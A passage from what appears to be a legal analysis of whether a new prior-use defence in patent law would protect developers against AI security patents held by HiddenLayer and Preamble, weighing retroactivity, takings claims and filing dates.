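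A related objection is that a defendant with a personal defence has less reason to get a bad patent struck down. Lemley answers that companies will still prefer to invalidate the patent when they can, because that protects them more reliably. But a volunteer threatened with the same patent would be worse off if the one company with the money to fight it relied on prior use instead.

Finally, a new defence might not help against the patents that developers worry about now. Congress did not apply the 2011 version of section 273 or section 287(c) to existing patents. If it exempted existing patents again, the new defence would not affect those that HiddenLayer and Preamble already hold. Congress could apply the defence to existing patents from the day the law took effect, but their owners would probably argue that the government had taken their property without compensation.

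Even if the owners lost that argument, few developers could use the defence against Preamble if its May 2022 filing date stands. Developers would have a better chance against HiddenLayer's patent on prompt classifiers, because its application dates from March 2024, when many companies already had chatbots to protect.
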